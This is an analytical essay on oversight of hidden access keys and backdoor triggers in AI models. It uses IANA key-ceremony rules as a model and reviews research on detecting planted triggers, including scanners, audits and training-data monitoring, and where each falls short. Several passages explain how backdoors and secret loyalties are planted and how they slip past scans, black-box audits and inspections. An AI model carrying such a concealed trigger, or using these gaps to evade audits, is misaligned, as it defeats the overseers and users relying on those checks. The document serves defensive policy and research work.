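A hash function turns any data into a short string, called a fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same fingerprint. Each log entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one, so altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the key holder sends the latest fingerprint to a few outsiders each day, it can't secretly change earlier entries.

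This protects only what is in the log, and an operator who runs a spare copy of the model with logging switched off leaves no entries there. Auditors therefore need to compare the log with records that other people keep, such as written approvals, computing bills and building entry records. In the Athens wiretap case, investigators found the hidden software in a record that the intruders had not managed to falsify.

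IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit and Accountability Policy* (2025) has several rules that would suit an AI key. At least two people from different roles must review the logs after each key ceremony and check them for tampering. IANA must store the logs offline and keep them for at least ten years. It must also record each time someone reads the audit records. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit Logging Procedure* (2025) requires two people in different roles to access the system logs in the secure facility.

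IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs from the ceremonies on its website, along with reports from independent auditors, according to its *DNSSEC Information*. But outsiders can't normally see the system logs. The holder of an AI audit key could similarly publish when it used the key, on which model and on whose orders, while withholding the conversations and technical details.

### Limits on what a key can do, and for how long

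IANA may use the root key only to sign one type of record and to prove that it has the key. Each signature is valid for 21 days at most. After IANA replaces a root key, it keeps the old one for 30 days and then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site.

An audit adapter could have similar limits. The audit order could fix the wording of the review instruction, which would stop an auditor from asking the model about its customers' opinions. The evaluator could destroy the adapter after the developer has had a chance to dispute the results, unless a court needs it.

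Expiry works much less well for a trigger in the weights, since nobody can make a downloaded copy stop responding to it.

If IANA loses track of a card or device while distributing a new key, it must treat that key as compromised and never put it into service, even if there is no sign of theft. Under an equivalent rule for audits, the evaluator would discard any adapter that had spent an unexplained hour on the developer's computers. Little would be lost, because the evaluator can train another.

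People are likely to use emergencies as an excuse for ignoring the rules, so it helps to write the exceptions in advance. If IANA fears it won't be able to hold a future ceremony, it can prepare signatures further ahead than usual, but only if executives at both organisations involved approve. An AI company and its evaluator could similarly agree in advance who may authorise an urgent audit and how soon someone else must review the decision.

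### Telling people afterwards

Some uses of a key have to stay secret for a while. For example, an investigator who suspects a company of planting a trigger would not want to warn it before the audit. One compromise is to disclose the use later, as US wiretap law does. Under Title III, which covers criminal wiretaps, people named in a wiretap order normally receive notice within 90 days after the tap ends, although a judge can postpone it.

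Once an audit is over, the developer should hear about each use of the audit key, and users should too if anyone read their conversations. An operator with a defensive trigger uses it on every request, so individual notices would be pointless, but users could at least learn from a general statement why the model might refuse.

Notifying people matters most when a key changes how a model treats them in particular, since they are unlikely to discover this themselves. A key holder who wants to discriminate against someone has a strong reason not to tell them, so it would be safer for the logging system to send notices automatically, with a judge's permission needed to delay one.

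### Employees and penalties

The people most likely to know about an undeclared trigger are those who helped build it. If each of them had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would speak up would be 40% with ten people and 14% with three. An executive who wanted to keep the trigger secret would therefore involve as few people as possible, and could involve fewer still by having AI agents do some of the work.

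Legal protection could raise the 5%. California's SB 53 already protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but a trigger that quietly favoured one company's products might not count as one. A better rule would protect anyone who reported an undeclared mechanism to a regulator, whatever its effect, and let them hand over evidence their employer considered a trade secret. The regulator would need people who could understand that evidence.

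Penalties have to take account of how rarely anyone gets caught. If abuse would earn a company G and the chance of discovery is p, a company that cares only about money will be put off by a fine F only if:

p × F > G

If abuse would bring in $50 million and had a 5% chance of being discovered, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. With better detection, smaller fines would be enough. Personal penalties could also help, since an executive who might go to prison can't treat the risk as a business cost. IANA can dismiss staff who deliberately break its security rules, which might deter an employee but not a boss who ordered the abuse.

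### Publish the mechanism and hide the key

Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key should need to be secret, has a practical basis. Engineers, suppliers and former employees all know parts of a design, and if the design leaks, the owner may have to rebuild the whole system. A key is small, few people need it, and the owner can usually replace it.

IANA's public policy even includes the PIN for the holders' smartcards, which is the same for every card. A thief who reads it would still need to get several cards and enter a guarded room.

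For an AI model, the principle suggests telling the public that a mechanism exists and what it does, and keeping only the phrase or adapter secret. A useful declaration would name the key holder, list the model versions that contain the mechanism, and give its measured error rates and the date it should stop working. Users could then object or choose another model, and any undeclared trigger would count as a breach.

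One objection to disclosure is that it encourages people to search for the key. Someone who learns that a model has a password for restricted chemistry has a reason to look for it and would know when they had found it.

There is some evidence for this worry. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger for a backdoor whose effect they already knew. The triggers were situations, such as a particular year, rather than fixed phrases. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a model further until it can state its own trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering trigger words from a model's weights in all twelve tests of one kind, even though the triggers' makers had tried to hide the evidence deeper in the network. An earlier version of the method had succeeded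 in eight.

A mathematical result suggests that better engineering won't fully prevent outsiders from learning a hidden trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that a model learns purely from labelled examples, some with the special response and some without. To plant the trigger, the training procedure has to learn the rule that separates the two groups. Anyone else with the model's files and as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so a rule that is too hard for outsiders to learn is also too hard to plant in this way.

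Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers hidden in lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position, the models learned to respond to it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a second model trained to spot the trigger was right 85% to 93% of the time. When the trigger depended on a combination of all 16 numbers, the models and the detector both scored about 50%, the same as guessing, even though the models had fitted most of their training examples.

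The proof assumes that the outsider has representative examples of the trigger working, which may be very hard to get. When Kaneko used an existing search tool to produce them, the method could recover triggers that combined up to eight separate phrases. Some attempts failed with nine phrases, and most failed with ten.

All these methods need the model's weights or the ability to train it. People who can only send messages to a hosted model are in a much weaker position, and the company can limit and log their attempts, so disclosing that a hosted model has a mechanism seems worth the small extra risk. The objection to disclosure is stronger for open-weight models, but it is an argument against building the mechanism into them at all, because people will search popular models for triggers whether or not the developer has declared any.

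### Can outsiders check the declaration?

A declaration is reliable only if the developer is honest. Even if five independent holders guarded the declared key perfectly, the developer could use an undeclared one. Planting a trigger takes minutes on a small model, so split custody does not constrain a developer that can train in a second trigger.

Li and colleagues call for tools that would list the triggers in a model, check them against the developer's declared policies and flag any that the policies don't cover. Nobody has built a tool that can do this reliably, but some existing tools can find part of what such a tool would need to find.

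In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner for detecting backdoors in AI models. It relies partly on a backdoored model's tendency to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor and to respond to garbled triggers. It also checks for two signs that a trigger is present: the model's attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, and the model's answer becomes much more predictable.

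The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them against these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It does not need to train the model further. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms.

Microsoft measures how predictable an answer is by its entropy. If the model gives the i-th possible next word a probability of pᵢ, the entropy is:

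−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that assigns equal probability to 1,024 possible next words has an entropy of 10 bits, and one that assigns all the probability to a single word has an entropy of 0. A trigger that always produces the same sentence stands out because it pushes entropy towards 0. A trigger that unlocks detailed medical advice stands out less because the advice can still be worded in many ways. This helps explain why the scanner works best on backdoors with one fixed response.

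That limit is a problem when checking a declaration, because a dangerous elicitation key would probably unlock a wide range of answers. The scanner may also miss ownership marks, and it can't examine a hosted model without access to the model's files. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends it as one defence among several.

A clean scan should therefore reduce an inspector's suspicion only a little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has an undeclared trigger, and a scanner detects half of such triggers and raises a false alarm on 2% of models without one. After a clean scan, the chance of an undeclared trigger is still about 5%. After an alarm, it is about 74%, which would justify an investigation.

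Even a real trigger may not be deliberate. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on TrojAI, a research programme that US intelligence agencies started in 2019. The programme found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses on their own by learning bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An inspector who finds such a weakness has to establish whether somebody planted it, and may not be able to tell from the weights alone.

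The programme's other findings were fairly discouraging. Statistical tests on the weights worked best on smaller models, when testers had other models for comparison, and were much less effective on large ones. Working backwards from the behaviour to the trigger was more successful but took far more computing power. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search. That now looks slightly too pessimistic for simple triggers, since Microsoft's scanner avoids much of the search by starting from text the model has memorised.

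*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proved that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits relying on a model's answers often miss a secret loyalty that activates only in narrow circumstances.

### Watching the training

If an inspector can't rely on finding a trigger in the finished model, the alternative is to look for evidence of somebody putting it there. Kaneko lists the routes by which a trigger can reach a model, and an inspector would need to cover all of them:

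- *Training examples.* The developer gives the inspector a fingerprint of the data before training starts, so that it can't swap the data later, and lets the inspector examine it.
- *Random numbers.* Training uses many of them, and some of the best-hidden backdoors depend on choosing them dishonestly. An outsider could supply them instead.
- *Direct changes to the weights.* The inspector records a fingerprint of each saved version and checks that honest training led from one to the next.
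- *Inputs and outside services.* A model can get a secret from its standing instructions or from another computer, so the inspector also has to see how the company runs it.

Checking the training conversations looks promising. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how worrying 100 randomly chosen conversations were. When one conversation in eight came from the set used to plant the loyalty, five of the seven with the highest rating were from that set. When the share was one in 32, one of the top three was. These numbers are small, but a single suspicious conversation can be enough to start an investigation.

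The monitor was much better at detecting that some conversations were tainted than at finding all of them. If one in eight conversations is tainted, a sample of 100 should contain about 12 tainted ones, so roughly seven probably didn't get the highest rating. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker might write training data too subtle for this kind of monitoring to catch.

Li and colleagues found that a small number of examples is often enough to plant a trigger, so a real one could leave far fewer traces. If a developer hid 20 tainted examples among a million, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have only about an 18% chance of seeing any of them. An automatic monitor could check the full million, but if it wrongly flagged one clean example in a thousand, the inspector would have about 1,000 false alarms to sort through.

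Checking the rest of the process is harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* discusses mathematical proofs that a trainer has followed an agreed procedure. These proofs require the random numbers to be chosen fairly. The inspector could supply them, several parties could generate them together, or the trainer could prove that it chose them fairly. Producing such a proof takes much more work than honest training, which is already very expensive for a frontier model.

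These proofs are also designed for a customer that chooses the training method and hires a company only for its computers. An AI developer chooses the data, the method and everything else itself. A proof that it had followed its own training plan would not show that the plan was free of hidden access mechanisms, so someone would still have to inspect the plan.

The inspector could more cheaply repeat parts of the training and compare the results. But if a developer planted a trigger in one of 1,000 stages and the inspector repeated 50 at random, there would be only a 5% chance of including the right one. Concentrating on the later stages would make sense, because a developer can add a trigger there quickly and cheaply. The inspector would also have to return after every update.

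Training records would be useful even if nobody had checked them in time. If an engineer reported a trigger two years later, investigators could search the data for the examples that created it and see who had added them. The developer should have to keep the records for years, as IANA does with its logs, and an outsider should hold cryptographic fingerprints of them. Missing records wouldn't prove that the developer had planted a trigger, but a law could make destroying them an offence in itself.

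Finally, the inspector has to confirm that the company is running the model whose training the inspector supervised. For a hosted model, the inspector needs to check the company's servers without warning, because the company could otherwise load the approved model just before each visit.
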